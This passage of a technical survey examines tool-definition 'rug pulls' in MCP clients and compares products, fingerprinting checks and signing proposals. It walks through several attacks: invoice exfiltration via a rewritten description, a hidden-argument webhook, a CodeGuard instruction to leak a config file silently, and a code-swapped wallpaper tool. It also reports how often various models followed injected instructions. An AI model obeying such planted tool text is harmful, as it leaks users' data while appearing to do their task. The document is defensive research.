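This suits people testing their own servers, who already know what they changed. It offers less protection to someone who connects a stranger's server and clicks refresh to get a new feature. OpenAI calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and warns about malicious servers that try to steal information.

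By default, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a tool changes anything. The user can have it remember the answer for that tool, but only for the current conversation, and it asks again after the conversation is reloaded. An old approval therefore can't cover changed definitions for long, whereas a permanent "always allow" in Claude Code can.

ChatGPT treats a tool as able to make changes unless the server's annotations label it read-only. It therefore has the same relabelling weakness as Codex and VS Code, although a new label takes effect only after the next refresh.

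OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which accounts can use these connections to make changes as well as read data. The developer mode guide includes Plus and Pro accounts, but the help page for custom servers limits Pro users to reading and fetching data.

### Copilot Studio applies changes as they arrive

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Microsoft says that when someone updates or removes a tool on a connected server, Copilot Studio "dynamically reflects these changes" so that users always have the latest version. Microsoft does not describe a reviewed copy that stays in use after a tool changes.

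The agent's builder has some control over new tools. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* describes an "Allow all" switch, which is on by default. If the builder turns it off, tools that the server adds later start turned off. Microsoft doesn't say that turning off the switch also blocks a new description or argument for a tool that is already on.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (30 June 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this. In its scenario, a finance team builds an agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The team adds an outside server that checks bank details, and the head of the service approves it without a separate security review.

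Later, a developer changes the checking tool's description but keeps its name and the summary that users see. The new text tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check, supposedly to detect fraud. If nothing in the setup requires another review, the new instructions then take effect without one, a stage Microsoft calls "silent re-trust".

An analyst then asks an ordinary question about a supplier. The agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the approved server. The server returns a believable answer and passes the data to the attacker. Each step looks normal by itself, and Microsoft says the default settings may raise no alert.

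Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it gives no numbers and names no victims. The scenario shows that the attack is possible in a product with these settings, but not how common it is.

Among other precautions, Microsoft advises companies to turn off "Allow all", scan tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, and block sensitive data in outgoing calls. Turning off "Allow all" would not have stopped this attack, because the team had already enabled the tool and its name stayed the same. A rule that recognised invoice data could have blocked the call. Requiring a person to approve the call might also have worked, if the analyst had noticed that a check on one supplier contained thirty invoices.

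Microsoft also tells companies to review changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to an agent's own instructions, but Copilot Studio's instructions don't describe a way to hold a changed description until it has been reviewed. A company that wants to hold changes may have to do so elsewhere, for example by running its own copy of the server and updating that copy only after a review. In a ChatGPT workspace, the rewritten description would have had no effect until an administrator published it.

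### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Boomi

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, is moving away from fixed tool lists. Developers have had to package the tool definitions with each agent, then resubmit and republish the agent to change even one description. Microsoft says this takes days to weeks. With the newer method, called dynamic tool discovery, Copilot fetches the definitions from the server in each session and compares them with the last known set.

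Automated classifiers then check every new or changed tool for harmful content and for instructions meant to hijack the model. Copilot blocks changes that fail, but Microsoft doesn't say whether users then keep the old definition. Levert (2026) welcomes the move in *Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins* because agents no longer keep an old tool list after the server has improved. Microsoft is introducing it for its own agents first and for other companies' agents later.

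The new method also lets a server send different users different tools, for instance according to their role or licence, whereas a frozen list gives everyone the same tools. But a hostile server could also send a harmful description to just one person, and the classifiers would have to recognise it without anyone else having reviewed it.

Administrators can see a banner saying that an agent's tools may change, but they have no separate switch to keep the old list. If they don't accept automatic changes, they have to block the agent or limit who can use it.

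Boomi, which makes software for connecting business systems, takes a stricter approach in its Agentstudio product. According to Boomi's *Managing MCP tools*, Agentstudio marks a tool "Stale" when it needs an update from its server, and agents can't use the tool until someone reviews and saves the change. Boomi says Agentstudio looks for updates when a user selects the server, shows a yellow notice if any tools are stale, and lists the changes on a review screen.

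With this design, the model can't keep calling a changed tool from an old description. But a harmless correction also stops the tool. And if Agentstudio checks for changes only when someone selects the server, it may not detect a change for a long time.

The table compares what each product does with a changed tool that keeps its name.

| Product | What has to happen before the new definition takes effect | What the model can use until then | Who can see that something changed |
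|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace | An administrator refreshes and publishes | Old definition | Administrator, after refreshing; diff described for Enterprise and Edu |
| ChatGPT public plugin | The update passes OpenAI's automated checks | Old definition | The plugin's developer |
| ChatGPT developer mode | The user refreshes the connection | Old definition | The user, after refreshing; no diff described |
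| Copilot Studio | No review described | Not applicable | Not described |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, packaged tools | The developer resubmits and republishes the agent | Old definition | The agent's developer |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, dynamic discovery | The update passes automated classifiers | Not described | Administrators see only a general banner |
| Boomi Agentstudio | Someone reviews and saves the change | Nothing; the tool is unavailable | Anyone who selects the server in Agentstudio |

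### The price of waiting

Broken calls are the most visible problem with a snapshot. Shay-NoodleSeed, in *MCP App updates / notification*, reported that users had to reconnect an app after each new version but were not told to. To them, the app "simply stops working", and many contacted the developer, thinking it was broken. A notice in ChatGPT would have prevented much of this confusion without weakening the review.

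Developers also have to support old calls for longer. One reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* says teams usually keep an old tool working for two or three more versions of their app. Another developer in the thread kept the schema compatible during a review that took about two weeks, and said users would otherwise have run into errors.

In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer reported a longer wait of almost two months for approval of a small fix to an app's interface. Someone replying in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission* explained that every resubmission started a new review. These individual complaints don't establish a typical waiting time, but they help explain why developers wanted a faster process.

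Daily scans should shorten the wait for most public tool updates. In a company workspace, updates wait indefinitely until an administrator refreshes the app. The delay can also hold back safety improvements. A developer might find that the model misuses a tool and add a warning to its description, but the snapshot would block the warning as it would an attack.

In return, ordinary users no longer have to judge each new definition. An administrator knows the company's data and can ask the server's operator about a suspicious argument, but one hurried decision affects everyone in the workspace. OpenAI's automated checks can examine far more updates than any administrator, but they can't account for a particular company's preferences, such as never wanting its tickets emailed to outsiders.

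For a company with sensitive data, the workspace snapshot is safer, provided that someone reviews the diff. OpenAI could make that review more likely by extending its daily scans to workspace servers and alerting the administrator when a definition changes. The old definition could stay in use until the administrator decided whether to accept the change.

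## Checks that compare a new definition with the approved one

A ChatGPT workspace holds back a changed definition until an administrator publishes it. Claude Code and VS Code have no comparable barrier, but a separate program can make the comparison that the client leaves out. Most such checks follow the same steps:

1. Choose which fields of the definition to compare.
2. Write those fields out in a fixed order.
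3. Compute a fingerprint, a short digest of the resulting text.
4. Store the fingerprint when someone approves the tool.
5. Compute it again whenever the server sends the definition, and compare the two.
6. If they differ, warn someone, hide the tool from the model, or refuse calls to it.

The second step, which puts the fields in a fixed order, prevents false alarms. Field order has no meaning in a JSON object, so a server might list `command` before `timeout_ms` one day and after it the next. Without a fixed order, this would change the fingerprint even though the tool was the same.

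A program that stores only fingerprints can report that a tool has changed, but it can't show what changed, because a fingerprint can't be turned back into the original text. To show a diff, as ChatGPT does, it has to keep the approved definition as well. The check also detects only changes, so it won't flag a description that was hostile from the start.

### Why the choice of fields matters

Suppose a user approves this tool:

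```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Read a text file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The server then adds an optional argument, `webhookUrl`, which sends the file's contents to a web address. The description stays the same. With made-up digests of four characters, three possible checks would give these results:

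| Fields in the fingerprint | Approved version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | `a41c` | `a41c` | No change found |
| Input schema | `58d0` | `c7e2` | Change found |
| Description and input schema | `7e90` | `2b3f` | Change found |

A client needs to compare both the description and the schema. If it checks only the description, it misses the new argument, which lets the model send the file to a stranger. The WhatsApp attack changed only a description, so a check on the schema alone would miss it. A client that uses annotations to decide whether to ask for approval, as Codex and VS Code do, also needs to compare those.

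### Vercel's drift functions

Vercel's AI SDK is a TypeScript toolkit for building AI applications. In release 7.0.19, from July 2026, Vercel added two functions, `fingerprintTools` and `detectToolDrift`, to catch injected descriptions and widened schemas before the model receives them. Developers have to call them themselves.

The security company Socket publishes the code changes in that release. They show that `fingerprintTools` covers a tool's description, input schema and title. It sorts the fields of each object by name, computes a digest with the hash function SHA-256, and returns a list of tool names with their digests. `detectToolDrift` compares a new list with an old one. For the `read_file` example it would return this:

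```js
{ added: [], removed: [], changed: ["read_file"] }
```

The result doesn't include what changed. A renamed tool appears once under `removed` and once under `added`.

Vercel leaves it to the application to store the approved fingerprints and respond to a difference. A developer who wanted to hide every unreviewed tool might write:

```js
const tools = await mcpClient.tools();
const current = await fingerprintTools(tools);
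const drift = detectToolDrift(current, approved);

for (const name of [...drift.added, ...drift.changed]) {
  delete tools[name];
}
```

`approved` holds the fingerprints that the application saved when a person reviewed the tools. Without the loop, the program would detect the change but still give the new definition to the model.

It is easy to store the fingerprints incorrectly. If the application keeps them only in memory, it has nothing to compare with after a restart, which is when Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day server changed its description. If it saves the latest fingerprints after every run, perhaps to stop repeated warnings, it approves each change automatically.

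The functions also leave out annotations, so an application that skips approval for read-only tools would need an extra check. The code sorts the fields of objects but keeps lists in their original order, so it will report a change even if a server only reorders the list of required arguments.

### mcp-scan lost its check

Invariant Labs released a scanner, mcp-scan, on 11 April 2025, ten days after its first warning about rug pulls. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the program reads the user's MCP configuration files, connects to the servers listed there, and checks their tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Its tool pinning feature used fingerprints to detect changed descriptions.

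The scanner missed the wider schema in Ameur and colleagues' test because its fingerprint covered only the description. The fingerprint used MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two texts with the same digest. An attacker in a rug pull could exploit this because they write both the approved description and its replacement, although making both pass for ordinary descriptions would be hard.

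A mismatch produced the message "Entity has changed". Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* classifies this as a warning to monitor, less urgent than the issues users should fix as soon as possible. According to the same reference, a tool the user has whitelisted appears in green even if the scanner detects a problem.

The scanner ran only when the user started it, so a client could load a hostile description days before the next scan. The scanner also opened its own connection to each server, so a server that could recognise the scanner might send it the old description and send the client the new one.

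The security company Snyk now maintains the program under the name Agent Scan. An earlier Snyk package page still listed rug pull detection through hashing, but Ameur and colleagues report that the feature was present through version 0.4.5 and gone in 0.4.6. Neither Snyk's package page for 0.4.6 nor the program's current introduction gives a reason. An April 2026 copy of that introduction, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists several risks that the program detects in MCP servers, such as prompt injection and tool poisoning, but does not list rug pulls.

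Agent Scan now evaluates a definition by its current content. According to Snyk, it combines local checks with an online service that receives the tools' names and descriptions. Companies can also have it scan employees' machines at regular intervals and report to a central console. Checking the current content may catch a rewritten description that contains obvious hidden instructions, even if nobody scanned the earlier version. But a changed description can look innocent without the old text for comparison, such as one that says "Amounts are in dollars" when they used to be in cents.

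Scanning has its own risk because the program has to start local servers to get their definitions. Agent Scan therefore shows the user each server's command and asks for consent before running it. The user would see a replaced command, as in MCPoison, but would have to remember the original to recognize the change.

### A wrapper between the client and the server

In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a beta of mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the client and the server and passes messages in both directions. The client connects to it as it would to any other MCP server, so it works with clients that have no built-in support for it.

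To use it, the user changes the server's configuration entry so that the client starts the wrapper, and the wrapper starts the server. For the Playwright server from an earlier section, the entry might become:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "playwright": {
      "command": "/path/to/mcp-context-protector.sh",
      "args": ["--command", "npx -y @playwright/mcp@latest"]
    }
  }
}
```

At first the wrapper blocks everything. As Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) explains, it doesn't forward the tool descriptions, so they can't influence the model before someone has read them. The user runs the wrapper in a terminal with the `--review-server` option, then reads and approves the server's instructions, tools and parameters. According to Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the wrapper saves the approved configuration in `servers.json`, and the user then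 restarts the client.

The wrapper compares the server's current instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas with the saved ones at each connection and whenever the server sends a change notification. It ignores the order of tools and parameters. Unlike Cursor's check on entries, this comparison would catch a new argument that arrived through `@latest`.

According to the announcement, the wrapper hides any tool that is new or whose description or parameters have changed, and leaves the others available. If the server's instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server, since those instructions can affect how the model uses every tool. The program's documentation is less precise and says that any deviation blocks tool calls until the user approves it.

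If the Desktop Commander user had the wrapper in place before the `shell` update, `execute_command` would disappear from the model's list until the user reviewed the new schema. Trail of Bits doesn't describe any message in the client, so the user might first notice that the model had stopped running commands. Once the user accepted the change, an "always allow" saved under the tool's name would apply again, so the user would be asked about `shell` only during the review in the terminal.

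The wrapper's review screen makes visible the control characters that a terminal would otherwise interpret as commands to move the cursor or change colours. A hostile description can use these characters to hide text from the person reading it.

The wrapper identifies a server by its command or web address, so even a trivial change to the command makes it a new server that needs approval. This gives only limited protection against MCPoison, because the wrapper has to start the replacement program to read its tool list, and a person who can edit the entry can also remove the wrapper from it.

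Hiding a tool can interrupt an unsupervised agent for a long time. If the refund agent used the wrapper, `issue_refund` would disappear at two in the morning and stay unavailable until someone reviewed the update. That is better than paying out $4,000 instead of $40, but the shop would need a way to alert whoever is on call. Trail of Bits warns that people will stop reading carefully if servers change often, and advises organisations in that position to have security engineers review changes centrally.

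### Asking only when a tool can do more

A fingerprint changes whether the developer corrects a spelling mistake or adds `shell`. Ameur and colleagues built a prototype, also a program that runs between client and server, that tries to distinguish such changes. It compares the old and new schemas and suspends a tool if the new schema accepts values that the old one didn't. If the change only restricts the tool, the tool stays approved.

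By default, the program treats every argument as potentially dangerous, so it asks for approval even when the new field is a harmless one like `priority`. The client can label particular arguments as harmless, but the server can't. The program also asks for approval if the comparison is too complicated to decide. It hides suspended tools from the model and refuses calls to them. It also checks every call against the approved schema.

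The researchers replayed six widenings from real servers, including Desktop Commander's `shell`. An ordinary compatibility check silently accepted all six, while the prototype and a plain fingerprint of the definition both stopped them. The prototype should also prompt the user less often than a fingerprint (a later section gives the numbers).

The prototype's check ignores descriptions, so a tool would keep its approval after a rug pull that rewrites only the description. The prototype also suspends a tool that loses its read-only label or is newly labeled destructive, but not one that the server relabels as safer. A client could combine the prototype's rule for schemas with a fingerprint of the description and annotations.

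### Checks that developers run before release

FastMCP, a Python framework for building servers, provides an example of how to fingerprint tools but no ready-made check. According to FastMCP, it defines no standard fingerprint because applications differ in which changes matter to them. The example fingerprint combines a tool's name, version and input schema. The developer stores the fingerprints after each build and compares them with those from the next build, so that other systems that depend on the tools can be notified of changes.

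This check could have helped the company behind `issue_refund` warn its customers, but only if the fingerprint included the tool's description, the only place where the switch from cents to dollars appeared. The example as written leaves the description out, though a developer can add it. The check doesn't protect users from a hostile developer, who has no reason to run it or report its result.

*MCP trust (toolprint)*, from the database company DataStax, describes a file, `toolprint.lock`, that lists every tool, prompt and resource a server offers, with a fingerprint for each. Developers keep this file with their code, so a changed definition shows up as a difference they can review, as a new version of a library would.

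### Signed definitions

All the checks so far work with existing servers. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes changing MCP itself. Under its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a tool's provider gives each definition a version number and uses a private key to sign the name, description, schemas and required permissions. Any change requires a new version with a new signature.

When a client receives a definition, it first checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks for an earlier approval:

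| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No earlier approval | Asks the user to approve the tool |
| A newer version | Asks the user to approve the new version |
| The same version with different content | Records possible tampering and asks the user |
| An older version | Allows it, warns or blocks it, according to the client's policy |

If the user agrees, the client stores the version, the permissions and a fingerprint of the content.

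Signatures help when someone other than the provider alters a definition. An intruder who took over the server but didn't have the private key couldn't validly sign a new version. In most rug pulls, however, the attacker is the provider and can sign the malicious version. The client then protects the user by comparing the new definition with the approved one and asking for approval again, which it could do without signatures.

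The proposal also has a version based on OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's behalf. Trail of Bits points out that with either version, the makers of clients and servers would have to change how they work, and server operators would need to manage keys, which MCP doesn't currently require.

No major client appears to have adopted ETDI. Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype in their own copy of the Python SDK, and Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* lists ETDI as a proposed extension. Ameur and colleagues' survey found no product that asks for approval again after a schema change, as ETDI would require.

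| Check | Fields it compares | When it checks | Response to a mismatch | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel AI SDK, from 7.0.19 | Description, input schema, title | When the developer's code calls it | Returns the tools' names | Developer, who writes the response |
| mcp-scan, up to 0.4.5 | Description | When the user runs a scan | Shows a warning | User |
| Snyk Agent Scan, 2026 | No comparison described; examines current content | During a scan, which companies can schedule | Not applicable | User or security team |
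| mcp-context-protector | Server instructions, descriptions, input schemas | At connection and after a change notification | Hides the tool, or blocks the server if its instructions changed | User, in a terminal |
| Ameur and colleagues' prototype | Input schema and some annotations | When the client requests the tool list | Hides the tool and refuses calls if the tool can do more | User |
| FastMCP's example | Name, version, input schema | Between builds | Reports the difference | Server's developer |
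| DataStax's toolprint | Each tool, prompt and resource definition | When a definition changes | Shows the difference for review | Developer |
| ETDI (proposal) | Whole signed definition | When the client receives a definition | Asks again, or rejects an invalid signature | Provider signs; client maker adds support; user answers |

### Changed code behind the same definition

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". The user approves it to download a picture and set it as the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider keeps the same name and version but changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds.

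None of these checks would reliably catch that change, because the fingerprint still matches and, under ETDI, the old signature is still valid. Ameur and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a tool behaved differently but its schema stayed the same. The harmful action succeeded under every rule they tried, including the one that triggers a prompt whenever the definition changes.

ETDI partly addresses this by allowing a signed definition to include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the underlying service accepts. If the contract changes, the provider has to issue a new version and the client asks the user for approval again. But the wallpaper tool could upload documents without any change to that contract, and a dishonest provider could leave the old fingerprint in place.

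For a local server, someone could review the code of each new release before installing it. Trail of Bits calls that a big undertaking, because servers reach users through many package managers. Users of a remote server can't do this review because they don't have the code.

The Trail of Bits wrapper has an optional scanner that can catch changed code if the code makes a tool return instructions for the model. The scanner checks each tool's output and quarantines any that seems to contain such instructions. The user can then inspect the output in a terminal and release it. But if the wallpaper tool uploads the documents and then returns a picture as usual, the scanner will miss the upload because nothing in the output is suspicious.

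## Whether the user or the model notices a harmful change

Testers sometimes report that a client "detected" a rug pull, which can mean any of three things. The client may have compared the new definition with the approved one, as the programs in the previous section do. It may have shown the new text in a dialog, where an attentive user could spot something odd. Or the model may have treated the new text as suspicious and refused to follow it.

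Only a comparison with the old text establishes that the definition has changed.

### The CodeGuard experiment

CodeGuard is an MCP server that helps programmers with tasks such as searching source files for credentials and checking a project's packages for known vulnerabilities. Its developer also added a switch that makes it behave like a server whose operator has turned hostile, and tested it in Claude Desktop, Cursor and Cline. The 2026 blog post *I built a security scanner that attacks you* describes the results.

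The rug pull used `get_report`, a tool that people call repeatedly to check on a scan. After three normal uses, the server added hidden instructions to the tool's description and left the rest unchanged. The instructions told the model to include a private configuration file in its answer and not mention it.

In Claude Desktop and Cursor, the user received a warning before the tool ran. In Cline, the approval dialog displayed the changed description, including the hidden instructions, but nothing marked it as new or dangerous. Cline's model didn't follow the instructions. None of the three clients showed a diff or asked the user to approve the tool again.

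The developer attributes the warnings in Claude Desktop and Cursor to the model, and another test supports this. A second CodeGuard tool had hidden instructions in its description from the start, and both clients again warned the user. They had no earlier version to compare, so the warnings must have been a response to the text itself.

These warnings protected the user but didn't reveal the hostile description or that the tool had been harmless until its fourth use. A user who had just run `get_report` three times without trouble might reasonably think the model was being overcautious.

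The developer doesn't report the models, the client versions or how many times each test ran. Each result could therefore come from a single attempt, and it's unclear whether a different model in the same client would have given the same warning.

It is also unclear when each client fetched the new description. All three had it by the end of the test, since either the model reacted to it or the dialog displayed it. The server changed the description after the client connected, but the developer doesn't say whether the server then sent a change notification or whether anyone restarted the client, so the experiment doesn't show whether Cursor now reloads the tool list during a session.

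Claude Desktop also warned about CodeGuard in a new conversation, before the developer had tried any attack there, because its memory feature had retained what happened earlier. This memory might help against a server that briefly sends a hostile description and then restores the harmless one. But an attacker who could tamper with the memory could add a false record that the server was safe.

### Seven clients in November 2025

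In November 2025, Huang, Huang, Tran and colleagues tested more clients, but in older versions. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, appeared in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* on 5 May 2026.

The researchers connected each client to a local server with harmful tool descriptions, then made an ordinary request, such as to add two numbers. The descriptions were written to make the model read private files, log the user's activity, create a link with a disguised destination, or download and run a script. They were harmful from the start, so the study doesn't show how a client handles a change after approval.

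"Static validation" in the table means an automatic check of a tool's metadata before the client accepts it. Five of the seven clients had no such check.

| Client | Model | Result of the four attacks | Static validation | Visibility of a call's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 prevented, 1 partly successful | None | Partial |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, on the default setting | 4 successful | None | Low |
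| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 prevented, 1 successful | Partial | High |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 prevented, 1 partly successful | None | Partial |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 prevented, 1 partly successful | Partial | Partial |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 prevented, 1 partly successful | None | Partial |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | 1 prevented, 3 partly successful | None | Low |

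Cursor did worst. In the file-reading test, its model read two credential files and passed their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The user saw a request to add numbers but no warning. Results were more mixed in the script test, where Cursor and Cline ran the script only when the user explicitly told them to and rejected an obviously suspicious address.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their reason is that all the clients except Gemini CLI used the same model, but their list of versions shows that only Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran solely on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cursor's failures could be due to the models its default setting selected. The three clients that shared a model differed much less. Claude Desktop and Continue prevented the file-reading attack, while Claude Code had only partial protection.

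The study is also inconsistent about what protected Cline's users. Cline responded to the file-reading attack with a message that began "I need to address an important security concern". In their feature comparison, the researchers attribute this response to pattern detection in the client, but elsewhere they attribute Cline's refusal to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The message sounds like a model's reply. If the model did write it, a user who switched models could lose the warning even though Cline itself hadn't changed.

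These versions are now a year old. Claude Code 2.0.25 predates support for change notifications, and Cursor had reached 3.22 by September 2026. CodeGuard's developer got a warning in Cursor, while the earlier researchers got none. The difference might be due to a better model, a change in Cursor, or a different attack.

### What a dialog can show

Huang and colleagues found that the dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values. An attacker can hide stolen text by having the model put it beyond the visible part of the line.

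Tool descriptions were even harder to find. According to the same study, Cline and Claude Code displayed them on a configuration page during setup, but users typically didn't see the full description when a tool ran. Someone who never reopened that page wouldn't see a later change there. *I built a security scanner that attacks you* describes a Cline dialog that did include the current description before each call. Cline may have added this between the two tests, or the researchers may have looked at different screens.

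Showing the description helps only users who read it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small user study in which 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Users who turn on full automatic approval see no prompts at all, and *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) cites usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users had done so.

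Some software makers still rely on the user to notice a harmful change. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) say they reported the rug pull problem to the maintainers of the MCP SDK, who rejected the report and replied that the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls". That is, the maintainers expect the client to have someone check each call. But that check can miss a rewritten description, and many clients don't require it by default.

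As the maintainers also argued, a notification controlled by the attacker is no protection, but a client can still compare definitions each time it fetches the tool list. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of 11 agent frameworks and found none that compares successive descriptions.

### How models respond to harmful descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also measured how often models follow harmful tool definitions and other text from a hostile server. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using the 11 frameworks and OpenAI's API directly. Each agent had access to a folder containing a planted secret, and a separate server recorded any attempt to send data to the attacker.

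Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed tests. Success usually meant that the agent had issued a call aimed at the attacker, but many of those calls went to a dummy tool that sent nothing. In 12.1% of the successful attacks, the researchers confirmed that the secret had arrived.

The attacks' success rate depended far more on the model than on the framework. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models weren't always safer. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, about twice that of Mistral Large 2.

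A model that resists an attack doesn't necessarily tell the user. In 530 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that mentioned the harmful description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood the attack in 453 tests but explicitly refused in only 17 of them. In most of the other 436, a user would have had no reason to disconnect the server, which could then send another harmful description with different wording.

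A warning doesn't guarantee safety either. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the attack only 10 times, but in 4 of those cases it had first identified the attack as a prompt injection.

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell that a description has changed. Each was a single request, and the frameworks fetched the tool list at most once per session, so the model had no earlier version to compare with.

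The low rates also depend on which attacks were tested. The scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar ones. In a different test, Anthropic found an attack success rate of 31.5% for the same Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The rate for its successor, Claude Opus 5, was 3.70%.

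OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports an improvement. The model resisted malicious instructions in third-party content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't report a separate figure for tool definitions. If the same rate applied to them, about one attempt in 500 would still succeed, and the operator of a popular server could target many users.

In 2025, models offered much less protection. The MCPTox benchmark reported attack success rates of up to 72.8%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which tested models of that period through Cline, found that Claude Sonnet 4 followed harmful descriptions in 96% of runs in the command-execution category. The model also completed the user's request in 97% of them, so a user who checked only the result would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

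### When the text gives no reason for suspicion

Models detect an attack most easily when the text contains an obvious instruction to do something the user wouldn't want. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time when a Chinese or German description presented the theft as a compliance step. Attackers can choose such wording in advance by testing it on the same public models their victims use.

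Simple automatic checks also depend on wording. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and missed attacks phrased as policies or written in another language. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 because they mentioned another tool by name. Such a scanner would help the five clients without static validation somewhat, but it would miss more than half of these attacks.

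Some harmful changes contain no instruction. The `shell` and `webhookUrl` arguments that Ameur and colleagues found in real updates are ordinary features with ordinary names. The new schema gives a model no reason to refuse it, because the risk depends on what the user agreed to before, which the schema doesn't include.

The model might then use the new argument without recognising the harm. Suppose a user approved a tool that summarises web pages, and an update lets it send each summary to a web address. A page the agent reads later could contain a polite request to send a copy to its author. The tool's description is accurate, and the model may treat the request as part of its task. A version check would have prompted the user about the new argument before the agent opened that page.

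Tests on browser tools suggest that models can't stop every attack by reading tool descriptions more carefully. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One attack that relied on a misleading description had an average success rate of 35% against the older models and 17% against the newer ones. Another, which relied on a malicious tool being present, had a 100% success rate against both groups.

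The table shows what each safeguard could contribute, assuming that the version check covers both the description and the schema.

| What the server does | Version check | Dialog with the full current description | Model reading the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds hidden instructions to an approved description | Finds the change | Visible to a user who reads it | May refuse, depending on the model and the wording |
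| Adds an optional `webhookUrl` and leaves the description alone | Finds the change | Not visible in the description; visible among the parameters if a call uses it | Nothing suspicious to find |
| Sends hidden instructions from the start | No earlier version to compare | Visible to a user who reads it | May refuse |
| Corrects a spelling mistake | Finds the change | Visible, but looks normal | Nothing suspicious to find |
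| Changes only the code | Finds nothing | Shows nothing | Nothing to read |

CodeGuard offered a file-reading tool whose definition didn't reveal its harmful code. The tool returned the file as expected but also sent part of it to an address the developer controlled. When the developer told each client to use the tool, all three did so without any warning.

### What a suspicious model adds

If a client silently reloads tool definitions and keeps old approvals, the model may be the only safeguard that examines a rewritten description before the tool runs. The model can refuse even if the user never sees a dialog, so it can help someone who chose "always allow" months ago. It can also catch a description that was malicious from the start, which a version check can't.

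Even with a version check, it is useful for the model to flag suspicious tool definitions, because an administrator in a hurry might accept a harmful update and the model could still refuse to act on it. The client could also suspend a tool when the model flags it, rather than leaving the user to decide what to do about a warning in the conversation.

Without such a step, a refusal protects only that one request, because the hostile definition remains in the client's list and the saved approval in the settings file. If the user then switches from Claude Opus 4.8 to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the approval still applies, although about eight times as many attacks succeeded against Haiku in the July tests.

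## How often definitions change, and what asking again would cost

A client could suspend a saved approval whenever the tool's definition changed and ask the user to approve the tool again. This works only if users get few enough of these requests to read them. How many they get depends on how often servers change their tools and which changes the client asks about.

### What changed in 604 releases

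Ameur and colleagues measured how often tool definitions change in servers that run on the user's machine. They chose the official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm, a large index of JavaScript packages. They sampled up to 20 releases of each server, published between January 2025 and September 2026, then installed them and requested their tool lists. In total, 604 releases of 39 servers responded. They compared each of these releases with the next one in the sample, which gave 565 pairs.

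| | 26 official servers | 13 third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive releases | 337 | 228 | 565 |
| Tools whose input schema changed | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| Changes that kept every old call valid | 63 | 517 | 580 |
| Those that also widened the tool | 34 | 378 | 412 |

In 167 of the 412 widenings, the server added an argument to a schema that had rejected unlisted arguments. In 134 it let an existing argument take more values, and in 129 it stopped rejecting unlisted arguments. Some widenings did more than one of these.

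Many widenings are harmless, but some are authority-bearing, meaning that they add or widen an argument that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. A program that flags arguments by name picked out 84 possible cases. Two researchers then labelled 176 arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found 10 that the program had missed, so at least 76 changes were authority-bearing.

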